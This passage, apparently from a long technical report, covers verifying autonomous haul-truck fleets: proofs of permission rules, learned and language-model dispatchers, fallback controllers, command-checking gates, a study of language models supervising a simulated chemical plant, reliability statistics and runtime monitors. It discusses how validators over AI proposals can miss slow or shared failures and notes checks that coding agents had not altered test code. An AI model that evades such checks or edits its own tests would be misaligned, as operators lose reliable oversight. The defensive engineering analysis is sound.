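Another objection is that verification takes too much work. Modelling part of the Remote Agent took about 12 person-weeks, though the checking itself took only one week. This objection is fairly weak for the mine's permission rules, which are short and rarely change. It would be much stronger against proving anything about the dispatch optimiser, which changes more often and whose errors are less dangerous.

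In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) recommend combining several methods, including formal proof, simulation and physical tests, and warn that formal methods can quickly become intractable. At the mine, it would be sensible to prove the permission rules and physically test the assumptions about braking, positions and radio. Each counterexample from the model checker should also become a test of the finished program, because a programmer may implement a correct model incorrectly. The number of tests needed must be worked out statistically, since the proof does not determine it.

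The Deep Space 1 team faced a similar choice in flight. It found the cause of the deadlock within a day and then wrote a fix. The mission's managers decided not to send the fix to the spacecraft, because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. They ran the rest of the experiment with the faulty code, and the experiment succeeded.

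## Checking decisions made by learned models and language models

Model checking suits the mine's permission rules because an engineer can read them and say exactly what they must never do. An engineer can do neither with a dispatcher that has learned from data. It chooses a shovel for Truck 12 by multiplying and adding thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, set during training. No single parameter represents the rule "avoid the crusher when it is busy", so an engineer cannot find that rule to read or correct it. Retraining changes most of the parameters, so a proof about the old version no longer applies.

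Even a readable dispatcher would be hard to verify, because nobody can completely specify a good assignment. "Two trucks never hold the ramp at once" is a complete specification, but whether truck 12 gets a good assignment depends on tonnage, fuel, ore quality, queues and what happens during the rest of the shift. Developers usually make do with a score instead.

*Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (Meng, Tian and Zhang, 2025) describes a dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts its parameters to raise its score. The simulated mine had 71 trucks, five loading sites and five dumping sites. The score rose with the tonnes delivered. It fell by 0.5 for each unit of time a truck waited and by 0.01 for each unit it spent driving, so a minute of waiting lowered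 the score as much as 50 minutes of driving. The researchers chose these weights and left out fuel, road wear and manned vehicles.

The trained dispatcher moved 11,059 tonnes, 23% more than the 9,018 moved by the best hand-written rule, which sends each truck where it can finish soonest. The paper's text gives the gain as about 10%. But the trucks waited 54% longer in total under the trained dispatcher, so a mine that judged dispatchers by waiting time would have picked the rule. The hand-written rules also did better with small fleets, possibly because small fleets behave in ways that the training did not cover. A storm or a network fault could suddenly leave a real mine with only a few trucks running.

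### What learned planners do now

Amazon can train models on far more data than any mine can. In mid-2025, along with its millionth warehouse robot, Amazon announced DeepFleet, a group of models that predict robot traffic, and said the models would improve the robots' travel time by 10%. In a technical account, Amazon explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing, whereas a trained model can quickly estimate how traffic will develop. According to this account, DeepFleet already helps assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but having the models produce the assignments is a longer-term goal. Amazon does not explain in the account how it measured the 10%.

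*DeepFleet* (2025) compares four models. The most accurate one overall predicts each robot's next action from its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. In 60-second forecasts for seven warehouse floors, its estimate of the time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%, and its robot positions were off by 8.7 metres on average. That is accurate enough to predict a queue, but not to keep robots apart. Even in the forecasts, a fixed rule separates them by making each robot reserve the floor cells it needs and wait if another robot already has them.

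Other designs also limit the learned model to decisions that cannot cause a collision. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses a learned model only to decide the order in which a conventional planner finds routes for the robots. Throughput rose by 25% on average.

A language model can choose from a list of feasible actions. In *Sim2Schedule*, Masum, de Oliveira and Emu (2026) used a language model to decide the order in which an open-pit mine should extract its blocks of rock. At each step, a simulator worked out which actions were physically possible, and the language model picked one. Its schedules achieved 94% to 99% of the best possible value. Mine scheduling is long-term planning, which is much slower than dispatch, but the same arrangement would work for dispatch.

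Language models can also write the planner. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Late Autumn*, let coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs, adapt a general route planner to one simulated warehouse with 100 robots. In six separate attempts, throughput rose by 22% to 60%. The result is ordinary code, so an expert can review it before it runs. The simulator also checked every move for collisions, and reviewers confirmed that the agents had not changed the checking code. A bad edit could therefore slow the fleet but could not cause a collision in an executed plan. The gains depended on the site's usual mix of tasks. When 80% of the tasks were outbound instead of half, four of the new planners had only 3% to 10% more throughput than the original, and the other two had 6% less.

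Some systems only advise people, such as Amazon's Project Eluna, which helps warehouse operators make decisions (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). At the other extreme, some models drive a robot's joints directly. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them.

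### Proving limits on the model itself

One way to gain assurance is to prove something about the learned model for every input within stated bounds. Suppose a tiny network predicts T, the minutes until an empty truck starts loading at Shovel 4. Its inputs are q, the number of trucks waiting there (0 to 4), and r, the wetness of the road (0 for dry, 1 for soaked):

T = 5 + 2·max(0, q − 2r) − max(0, q + r − 2).

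The drive alone takes 3 minutes, so any prediction below 3 must be wrong. To prove that the network never predicts less than 3, an engineer first works out the range of each part. The first maximum lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 3, so T is at least 5 + 0 − 3 = 2. This bound is too low to prove this because it combines extremes that cannot occur together. If the engineer splits q into the ranges 0–2, 2–3 and 3–4 and repeats the calculation, T is at least 4, 3 and 4 respectively, which proves that the prediction is never below 3.

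The network is still badly wrong. With two trucks waiting, it predicts a trip of 9 minutes on a dry road and 4 minutes on a wet one, perhaps because the mine ran fewer trucks on past wet days. An engineer would find this error only if they thought to check that rain never shortens the predicted trip.

Exact checking quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, because each maximum can be zero or positive, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n cases. This may be manageable for a small travel-time predictor, but not for DeepFleet's most accurate model, which has 97 million parameters. The proof also stops applying when an input goes out of bounds, such as when a fifth truck joins the queue, so the software has to check the inputs every time. The method suits language models poorly because their inputs have no useful bounds, and nobody can write a formula for understanding a sentence correctly.

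### Falling back to a simple controller

The Simplex design leaves the learned controller unproven and pairs it with a simple controller that engineers can prove safe. A third program, the switch, transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

The switch to the simple controller must leave the truck enough room to stop. At 40 kilometres an hour on the wet ramp, a truck needs 52 metres. Suppose a learned controller chooses the truck's speed and the simple controller only brakes. If the switch checks twice a second, the truck can travel 5.6 metres between checks, so the switch has to act when about 58 metres are left. In general, let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The learned controller may stay in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is also in R.

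For dispatch, the simple controller could be a fixed assignment of trucks to shovels. Suppose this assignment is proven to avoid deadlock only when at most two trucks are at Shovel 4. If the learned dispatcher has already sent five trucks down the ramp, the fixed assignment takes over a jam that it cannot clear. The switch therefore has to act when the learned dispatcher tries to send a third truck.

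A mine produces less while it runs on the simple controller. In Meng and colleagues' simulation, a fixed assignment moved 7,402 tonnes, a third less than the learned dispatcher. Using the fixed assignment for one hour of an eight-hour shift would reduce the shift's output by about 4%. A mine can accept that loss occasionally, so it can set the switch to act early.

### Checking each command before it is sent

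The remaining option is to let any program propose commands and test each one before sending it. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) built such a check for simulated robot teams in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*. It tests whether a proposal follows the task order, fits the robots' abilities and remaining energy, meets the timing constraints, complies with locks on shared resources, and avoids disturbing protected work. If no proposal passes, the system makes no new commitment.

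In 30 simulated construction jobs, the system made no invalid commitments with the check and an average of 26.7 per job without it. The zero is unsurprising because the check itself defines most of what counts as invalid. The share of tasks completed safely hardly differed, at 92% with the check and 90% without it. A cost formula ranked the proposed assignments, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes a language model would make. Checking took roughly a tenth of a second per decision, which suggests it is fast enough for dispatch.

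At the imaginary mine, the human supervisor types at 14:00 that the grader needs the ramp for twenty minutes. The language model proposes several commands. Fixed rules first check that the language model may issue each kind of command, that the trucks and road sections exist, that the positions are recent, and that the command doesn't conflict with any permission already in force. If a command passes, a simulator runs the next 30 minutes with and without it and compares the queues, the output and the number of times trucks meet.

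| Proposal | Fixed rules | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the ramp once Truck 30 has left it | Pass | No truck gets stuck | Sent |
| Send Trucks 12, 15 and 18 to Shovel 2 | Pass, because each truck could go there | Truck 18 finds no room and blocks a junction | Amended: Truck 18 goes to Shovel 1 |
| Reopen the ramp at 14:20 | Fail, because the grader is still on it | Not run | Refused |

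When a command fails, the language model receives the reason and may try once more. The amended command goes through both tests again, because sending Truck 18 to Shovel 1 could cause a different problem. If the amended command also fails, the trucks keep their current assignments.

The simulation takes a few seconds, and during that time another truck may claim the last place at Shovel 1. The server therefore has to check the fixed rules again when it sends the command, and nothing may change between the check and the sending. Otherwise the system would have the same fault that stopped the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, where a change could occur between a check and the step that relied on it.

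### Errors that pass the checks

A plan can obey every rule and still be slightly worse than the one it replaces. Tang, Zhang and colleagues treated throughput differences below about 2.4% as noise in their simulator, so a mine that checks plans in simulation might reasonably ignore a 1% loss. But thirty such losses in a row would cut output by 26%, and every plan would pass because the simulation compares it only with the one before. The mine can detect this decline by also comparing the learned dispatcher with a fixed reference, such as the best hand-written rule, over a whole week.

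The checks also fail when they share a mistake with the planner. If the map puts the top of the ramp 30 metres too low, the language model, the fixed rules and the simulator will all treat those 30 metres as clear. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists stale sensor data and incomplete rules among the reasons a bad plan can pass verification. Tang, Jia and colleagues state this limit formally. Their guarantee holds only if the recorded state never appears safer than the real one.

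A plan can pass verification even when it misinterprets the request. *As You Wish* (2026) describes farm robots that use language models to turn a person's request into both a mission plan and the temporal-logic formulas used to verify it. If the models misread "the north field" as the south field in both, the plan will satisfy the formulas and the robot will go to the wrong field. A person should write the safety formulas in advance, and the supervisor should see which machines and places a command affects before it is sent.

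When Tang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code written by the agents, they found a planner that scored a set of moves and then redrew its random tie-breaks, so the robots could make different moves from the ones it had scored. Another planner spent up to 0.88 seconds on a trial search and then gave the main search a new limit of 1 second, although the whole decision had a limit of 1 second. Neither fault lowered the score, and the reviewers found them only by reading the code.

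### Language models supervising a chemical plant

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested a command check in much more detail. The supervisors were large reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. The study simulated one chemical process, not a fleet, but its layers resemble the mine's, with conventional controllers running the valves and the language model supervising them.

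The process, Tennessee Eastman, is a standard test problem. A reactor that gives off heat feeds a chain of vessels, and unreacted gas flows back to the start, so a disturbance in one place spreads to the others. The language model received a summary of the plant's state when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, up to 12 times in 48 simulated hours. It could change nine target values, switch on ready-made control loops, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down, but it could not move the valves.

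Fixed rules checked the size and timing of each change. For changes to targets and control loops, a simulator then ran the next six hours with and without the change. It rejected any change that would cause an emergency shutdown, make one happen sooner, or leave too little margin below the pressure or temperature limit. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. Alhazmi gave the simulator the plant's exact state and the disturbance under way, information no real plant could provide, so that nobody could blame the remaining failures on poor data.

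In five of the 13 scenarios, the basic controllers were sufficient and the right decision was to do nothing. In another five, the basic controllers alone led to an emergency shutdown. The last three involved a change in the product's composition. Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, giving 39 episodes per supervisor. The comparison included full conventional control, with all the ready-made loops switched on from the start, and a script of nine simple rules.

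| Supervisor | Episodes without emergency shutdown (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Correct final diagnosis (of 39) | Mean output (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic control only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| None, full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
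| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The language models were far better than the script at diagnosing problems but no better at avoiding shutdowns. Full conventional control produced more than any of them and made no needless interventions. On this evidence, a plant with good conventional control would benefit from using a language model to diagnose problems but would have little reason to let it issue commands.

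The models' performance also depended on what the summary included. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet-5 left the product 13.6 percentage points off its target composition. After Alhazmi added a line stating the gap between the target and the actual value, the error fell to 0.2 points.

All three emergency shutdowns under the language models involved the liquid level in the last vessel. In one, Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort attributed the problem to a sticking valve and switched on the right control loop too late. In another, GLM-5.2 took five actions against a disturbance that would have settled by itself. In the third, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly but then abandoned that diagnosis. Each action that ran was acceptable over six hours, but together the actions upset the vessel over 10 to 22 hours, which checking one action at a time could not detect.

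Alhazmi then repeated the 39 episodes for Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the simulation check and then without any checks. The plant kept running in every episode both times, as it had with the checks on. In the original run, the simulation check had vetoed none of the 468 decisions, and the fixed rules had rejected three proposals because their steps were slightly too large.

A small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four scenarios tested a stricter gate to limit the needless interventions. It measured autonomous coverage, the share of time the system ran without handing control to an operator. The gate reduced coverage from 1.00 to 0.408, which would leave an operator in control for about 28 hours out of 48. When the simulator no longer had information about the disturbance, coverage fell to 0.845 without the gate and 0.395 with it. The pilot is too small to give a reliable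 figure for the coverage lost to a stricter gate, but a mine should measure that loss before it decides that one human supervisor is enough.

### A check that almost never fires

The 468 decisions are weak evidence that the simulation check is unnecessary, because few of them were actions. Claude Sonnet-5 took an average of 2.54 actions per episode, or about 99 in all, and decided to do nothing the rest of the time. Even if 99 independent actions include no bad ones, the true rate of bad actions could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 60 bad assignments a day at a mine that makes 2,000. The true rate could be even higher here, because the 99 actions came from only 13 scenarios and so were not independent.

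The experiment also removed the validator from a supervisor whose proposals it rarely rejected. The validator rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2 and 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Alhazmi did not repeat those runs without it, so it is unknown whether the rejections prevented anything. A mine that switched to a cheaper language model, or whose supplier updated the current one, could not assume that rejections would remain rare.

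However, the simulation check vetoed only two proposals in the whole study, both from Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort in the episode that still ended in a shutdown. (This contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that all three shutdowns occurred without any rejections.) The check was not shown to have saved the plant in any episode. Such checks also take computing time and can wrongly block a good command.

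So the simulation check was largely untested, and it did not test for what went wrong when the plant did fail. Running the plant normally for longer would not show whether the check works. An engineer can find out much faster by giving it plans known to be bad, such as one that sends five trucks to Shovel 4 or one that causes trouble only after several harmless-looking steps. The mine's 30-minute simulation, for example, would approve a plan that leaves the crusher without ore three hours later. If the check misses slow failures like this, the engineer should lengthen the simulation or test whole sequences of commands.

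The fixed rules that protect permissions, however, have to stay even if they never block a command, because at the blind bend only the permission prevents a head-on collision at full speed.

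## Testing the fleet and judging how much evidence is enough

A test can expose a fault in minutes, but showing that the remaining faults are rare can take longer than a mine operates. Suppose the imaginary mine is replacing its dispatcher and permission server with a new supervisory system. Its engineers should first look for faults where a failure would do no harm, and then work out what they can conclude from a period without failures.

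### From replay to mixed traffic

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code advises mines to start small, build up capacity gradually and commission machines in a segregated area. Testers should document their procedures and be able to trace each result to a version of the system. The mine could apply this advice in six stages. The durations and counts below are only examples.

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when |
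|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged shifts | The proof of the permission rules is complete, and the logs include storms and network faults. | Over a year of logs, the software grants no permission that conflicts with a recorded position. |
| Simulation | The simulator has correctly predicted braking distances, travel times and message delays. | A planned search, repeated after the last fix, finds no collision or deadlock. |
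| Real control software with simulated trucks | The final software runs on the computers the mine will use. | It runs for two weeks and recovers from every planned crash, restart and network failure. |
| Silent running beside the existing system | A technician has confirmed that the new system cannot send orders to trucks. | After 30 days, including heavy rain, engineers can explain every difference in permissions. |
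| Closed area with four trucks | No manned vehicle can enter, and every stop switch works. | The trucks make 300 stops, wet and dry, without leaving their sections. |
| Mixed traffic | Manned vehicles have working transmitters, and their drivers have trained with the system. | The fleet grows to 10, 20 and then 40 trucks, with a month at each size and no wrong permission. |

The mine should set the exit criteria before a stage begins, because a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to make excuses for failures. Some defects will still be open when a stage ends, and the code calls for a formal process to manage them. The mine might accept a known display fault, for example, but never an unexplained permission. If engineers change the software, the new version goes back to replay.

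Replay tests a new dispatcher on real traffic, but the log stops being reliable once the dispatcher makes a different choice from the one recorded. If Truck 12 went to Shovel 4 and the new software would have sent it to Shovel 1, the log doesn't record how the queues would have developed. A simulator can continue from that point, but its results are reliable only as far as its model of the trucks is accurate. Running the final software on the computers it will use in operation then exposes faults in timing, memory and restarts that a simplified server in a simulator doesn't reproduce.

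In silent running, the new system receives live data and works out orders that nobody carries out. When it disagrees with the old system, it can be hard to tell which was right. Suppose the new system refuses Truck 12 the ramp, the old one grants it, and the truck drives down safely. The refusal might still have been correct if Truck 30 was about to enter from below and stopped only because of a fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with a monitor that makes a driverless car brake. A safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't, and their answer depends on their model.

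In the closed area, the server can control 36 simulated trucks alongside the four real ones, so that it runs at full load. The mixed-traffic stage then adds the grader, the water truck and people on foot. Before that stage, the mine should have evidence that each of the NSW Resources Regulator's five critical controls works. The regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) also describes a temptation to widen the use of autonomous machines without managing the new risks. If the mine later opens another road to the trucks, it should apply the entry criteria again.

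### Searching for failures

Ordinary shifts mostly repeat easy situations. Suppose a collision requires a wet ramp (2% of the time), a manned vehicle near the top (5% of the time), and a lost cancellation message (once in 1,000 grants). If these are independent, they coincide once in a million grants. At 2,000 grants a day, that is once every 500 days on average. A tester who sets up all three conditions can examine the situation in every run.

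The mine's testers could vary the number of trucks, the weather, the share of lost messages, the age of position reports, the errors in the map and the movements of manned vehicles. Four settings for each of these six factors give 4^6 = 4,096 combinations. If the simulator takes 90 seconds to run half an hour of traffic, one computer can try them all in just over four days.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's list of scenarios is a good source of test settings. It includes delayed, misdirected and hacked messages, outdated survey plans, sliding trucks and operators who override an alarm. It also includes accidental switches between autonomous and manual modes, and technicians who are still aboard when a truck starts work. Past accidents supply more cases, such as the sudden storm at Jimblebar and the excavator at Wilpinjong that sent no position reports.

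A fixed set of combinations can still miss failures that depend on exact timing, so the testers should also use a search program. The program scores each run by the smallest distance between two vehicles, then slightly changes the lowest-scoring runs and runs them again. For example, Truck 12 might pass the grader at 30 metres in one run, pass it at 18 metres in a variant where the grader's position arrives two seconds late, and hit it in another where the position arrives four seconds late.

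A search like this shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Importance sampling can estimate the frequency by making rare conditions common in the tests and then correcting for it. Suppose rain falls in 2% of real hours, but testers include it in half of 10,000 simulated runs, and 25 of the rainy runs end in failure. Each rainy run counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of an ordinary one. The estimated chance of failure is 25 × 0.04/10,000, or 1 in 10,000 runs. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the figure for rain.

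Testers also have to decide when to stop. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for a stronger statistical basis for that decision in scenario testing. A search may find nothing because the search itself is poor. Testers can check this by planting a known fault, such as the rule that releases the ramp when only the front of Truck 30 has left it, and measuring how long the search takes to find it.

### Checking the simulator

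In *Verifying Autonomy for Offshore Renewable Energy Applications*, MacDonald, van Stappen and colleagues (2022) give what they admit is a slightly contrived example of validating a simulator. An autonomous vessel has to stay at least 10 metres from a stationary one while passing it. The smallest distance is 11.0 metres in simulation but 9.4 metres in a physical test. The engineers find that the simulation left out a wind of 5 metres a second that blew during the test. With the wind added, the simulated distance falls to 9.9 metres.

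The corrected simulator gives the right verdict, but it is still half a metre too optimistic. A manoeuvre that it puts at 10.3 metres could break the rule when carried out on the water. The test that led to the correction can't show that the correction is right in general. To check that, the engineers should use the simulator to predict the result of a different manoeuvre in a different wind before they measure it.

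A simulator can match the real trucks' average stopping distance and still miss dangerous cases. Suppose the mine records 1,000 stops, of which 980 on dry road take 24 metres and 20 on the wet ramp take 52. The average is 24.6 metres, and a simulator in which every truck stops in that distance matches it exactly. But if trucks have 40 metres to stop, the simulator shows no overruns, while the real trucks overrun 20 times. The best model in Amazon's DeepFleet had a similar gap, forecasting congestion much better than the positions of individual robots.

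Engineers should therefore compare the simulator with measurements separately for each surface, load and gradient, and look at the longest stops as well as the average. Ordinary operation provides few measurements in rare conditions, so the mine has to create those conditions. For example, the water truck can soak a slope in the closed area while loaded trucks brake on it at increasing speeds.

### Trials offshore

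Offshore operators have a strong reason to test robots ashore first, since one that fails at sea may be 100 kilometres out. MacDonald and colleagues describe four levels of physical testing. Laboratory tests, often in an indoor tank, check basic functions. Representative tests add some real conditions. For example, engineers tried BladeBUG, a robot that crawls along wind turbine blades, on a retired blade. Operational tests use surroundings close to the real ones, but without other machines or work nearby. Demonstrations take place at a working wind farm, alongside its other operations, and differ from commercial service only in how long they last.

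In this order, the robot meets other traffic last. That suits a single inspection robot, but most of the new hazards in the imaginary mine come from machines interacting, so its tests need many simulated trucks from the second stage onwards.

The shipbuilder Royal IHC used simulation in a similar way for a vessel that takes technicians to wind turbines. The vessel's control system chooses each action and waits for an operator's approval. The company connected the actual control software to a simulated ship, varied the wind, waves and currents, and checked the logs for any entry into the turbines' safety zones. It also tested a scale model in a wave basin and used the measurements to improve the simulator.

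MacDonald and colleagues value demonstrations mainly for convincing customers and investors. They note that a demonstration may cover fewer scenarios than earlier simulated trials and contributes less to development. They acknowledge that watching a robot work gives people confidence, even when that confidence is not fully justified. A month-long demonstration (720 hours) without a failure supports only a claim of less than one failure in 240 hours.

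### Three million hours

That figure comes from a short calculation. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the test must be long enough that a system with rate r would get through it without failing only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence measures how hard the test is for an unreliable system to pass. It is not a 95% probability that the rate is below r, because that probability would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

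For a rate of one failure in a million hours, T is 3 million hours. Forty trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year accumulate 240,000 truck-hours annually, so they need 12.5 years to reach T. This calculation is right for faults that arise separately in each truck, such as a worn brake. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/r, or nearly 20 years.

Running more trucks doesn't multiply the evidence about common-cause failures in the supervisory system. If the server restarts and loses its record of which truck holds the ramp, it loses it for all 40 trucks at once, so an hour of operation counts as only one hour of testing for that fault, however many trucks are running. One supervisory system running all year accumulates 8,760 hours, so it needs about 342 years to reach 3 million.

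Counting permissions instead of hours does not shorten the test, even though more trucks send more requests. At 2,000 permissions a day, one failure in a million hours is one in 83 million permissions. Demonstrating that rate takes 250 million permissions, which would still take 342 years.

Combining operating hours from several mines helps more. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes more than 360 self-driving trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore operations, which span 17 mines. At 6,000 hours a year each, 360 trucks would accumulate 3 million truck-hours in 17 months. The supervisory software would need 20 years to accumulate 3 million hours, even if all 17 mines ran separate copies of it. A fault that appears on a particular date would affect every copy at once, so the copies' hours could not be added together as evidence about that fault.

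All these figures assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, but rain breaks both assumptions. If roads are wet 2% of the time, 3 million truck-hours include only 60,000 on wet roads. Those 60,000 hours support a claim of less than one failure in 20,000 hours on wet roads, 50 times weaker than the overall claim.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses what happens when test results may depend on one another. In some of its scenarios, a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with a few, because a long run without failures can be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

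The software also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for using test results to support a reliability claim. If the mine updates its server every three months, each version runs for about 2,190 hours. If a version runs that long without a failure, its record supports a claim of less than one failure in 730 hours, or about one a month.

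The hours needed to justify using the system can come only from using it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem for self-driving cars and proposes that developers decide whether to deploy by combining validation, sound engineering, feedback after deployment and safety culture. The imaginary mine can also limit trucks to 29 kilometres an hour at the blind bend. At that speed, a wrong permission should end with two trucks stopped nose to nose, so the mine can gather evidence about the permission server before it relies on permissions alone to prevent a collision.

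### What a proof can contribute

The mine's engineers already have some evidence before testing, because they have proved the permission rules in a model. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to combine such evidence with test results. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g. The method then assumes the worst case that fits this statement. If testing produces no failures, the worst case is that the failure rate is either g or just above r, because a system only slightly worse than r is the hardest bad system to detect.

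Let θ be the confidence before testing. After T hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below r is at least

θe^(−gT) / (θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT)).

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, an assessor using classical statistics needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in this needs 476 million.

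The same method is of limited help to the mine. Suppose its engineers are 90% confident that the supervisory system fails no more than once in 100 million hours, and want 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours. They still need about 755,000 hours, or 86 years, of faultless running. To finish within one year, they would need the proof and other earlier evidence to give them about 94.96% confidence in the lower rate before the test began, because the year of running would add only 0.04 percentage points.

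Testing is much more useful for supporting a modest claim. With no prior evidence, the mine would need 3.4 years of testing to support a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours. Ten months would be enough if the mine were already 90% confident that the rate was no higher than one failure in a million hours. A second layer of protection, such as limiting the trucks to a speed at which they can stop for each other, can make this modest claim acceptable for the server.

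The main objection is that the 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. Mines have published no such record for permission servers. The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 is a reason for caution, because it deadlocked in flight even though engineers had model-checked part of it. The method is easier to defend than choosing a complete probability distribution for convenience, which adds assumptions that a test without failures can't correct. But its result still depends on the number the assessor supplies. Salako and Zhao find that if initial confidence is too low, even favourable tests will eventually reduce it.

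Proof is more useful for dividing the problem into parts, because the mine can test the proof's assumptions directly, and trucks brake far more often than they collide. The 300 stops in the closed area support a claim that fewer than 1 stop in 100 overruns, and 3,000 stops without an overrun would support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. For brakes, evidence from different trucks can be combined, provided that the tests cover all the trucks and surfaces.

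A supplier may also offer its record from another mine as prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much such a record counts for a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous, the car still needs 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software, so a small doubt about whether old evidence still applies can greatly increase the testing needed.

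### Published safety records

Manufacturers and mines mostly publish the tonnage their trucks have moved. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, reports 11.5 billion tonnes for trucks running Komatsu's system. Tonnage can give a rough estimate of how far the trucks have driven. The Construction Index reports 500 million tonnes for Roy Hill, which corresponds to about 11.7 million kilometres at the distance per tonne that Epiroc reported for the mine. Estimating a collision rate also requires a count of collisions. If the trucks had no serious collision in those 11.7 million kilometres, the record would support a rate below one in 3.9 million kilometres.

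An injury record is also weak evidence that the supervisory system keeps vehicles apart. Driverless trucks have nobody in the cab, so injuries can fall even if collisions don't. Suppose a fleet has two collisions a year, and one in 50 collisions injures someone. The mine would have an 82% chance of going five years without an injury, despite ten collisions. Removing drivers from the cabs protects them, but the NSW Resources Regulator notes that people still enter autonomous zones for inspections, repairs and road maintenance.

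Some makers may cite a falling number of human interventions as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims for driverless cars on such trends. At a mine, the number could also fall because the supervisor has become less attentive.

Comparisons with manned fleets often rely on models. Singh describes a simulation based on American mine accident records that put the probability of a collision on a morning shift at 0.209 for a manned fleet and 0.017 for an autonomous one. Singh notes that these estimates depend on assumptions about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, and that nobody has confirmed them in the field. The twelvefold difference therefore isn't evidence that autonomous trucks rarely fail.

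Regulators' counts are more independent, but they rarely include the hours worked. The Coalface's *A New Direction to Improve Safety* reports 783 adverse vehicle interactions in five years at surface mines in New South Wales, about three a week, but doesn't separate driverless from manned vehicles. Reporting rules also differ between states. New South Wales requires mines to report any collision involving a vehicle or mobile plant, while Western Australia's code treats a near miss with an oncoming vehicle as only potentially reportable. A mine could appear safer only because its state has narrower rules.

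Even a full count of failures can mislead if it omits their type. Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor with four errors: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A summary that recorded only "four failures" could equally describe four unnecessary interventions or four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that analysts who try to treat such summaries cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

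The industry now accumulates enough operating hours to answer some of these questions. Singh reports that there were 3,832 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2025. If each works 6,000 hours a year, the total is about 23 million truck-hours a year. That would be enough to measure the rate of serious collisions per truck quite well if mines reported every collision and the hours worked. To judge a particular supervisory system, an assessor would also need each site's software version, the hours that version ran, and every wrong permission it gave, including those that a truck's own brakes made harmless.

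## Monitoring the fleet and containing faults

Some faults will get through every proof and test, so the mine has to detect them while the trucks are running and limit the harm. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running system and reports or reacts when the system breaks a stated rule. Unlike a model checker, which searches all possible events, a monitor examines only those that occur, but it watches the real trucks, radio and roads.

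### From a requirement to a monitor

Suppose the mine requires every permission to be acknowledged within two seconds, and a truck to stop if one isn't. The rule keeps a truck off the ramp when no cancellation or stop order can reach it. But the rule is too vague to program because it doesn't specify who acknowledges what or when the two seconds begin.

The engineers settle on three messages. The server sends a numbered grant, the truck replies with an acknowledgement, and the server answers with a receipt. The truck must get a receipt with the right number within two seconds of the grant's arrival.

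Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, describe a chain of tools that turns such a rule into a working monitor. In the first tool, FRET, an engineer enters the requirement in fixed fields. For this rule, they could be:

- Scope: while the truck drives autonomously
- Condition: when a grant arrives
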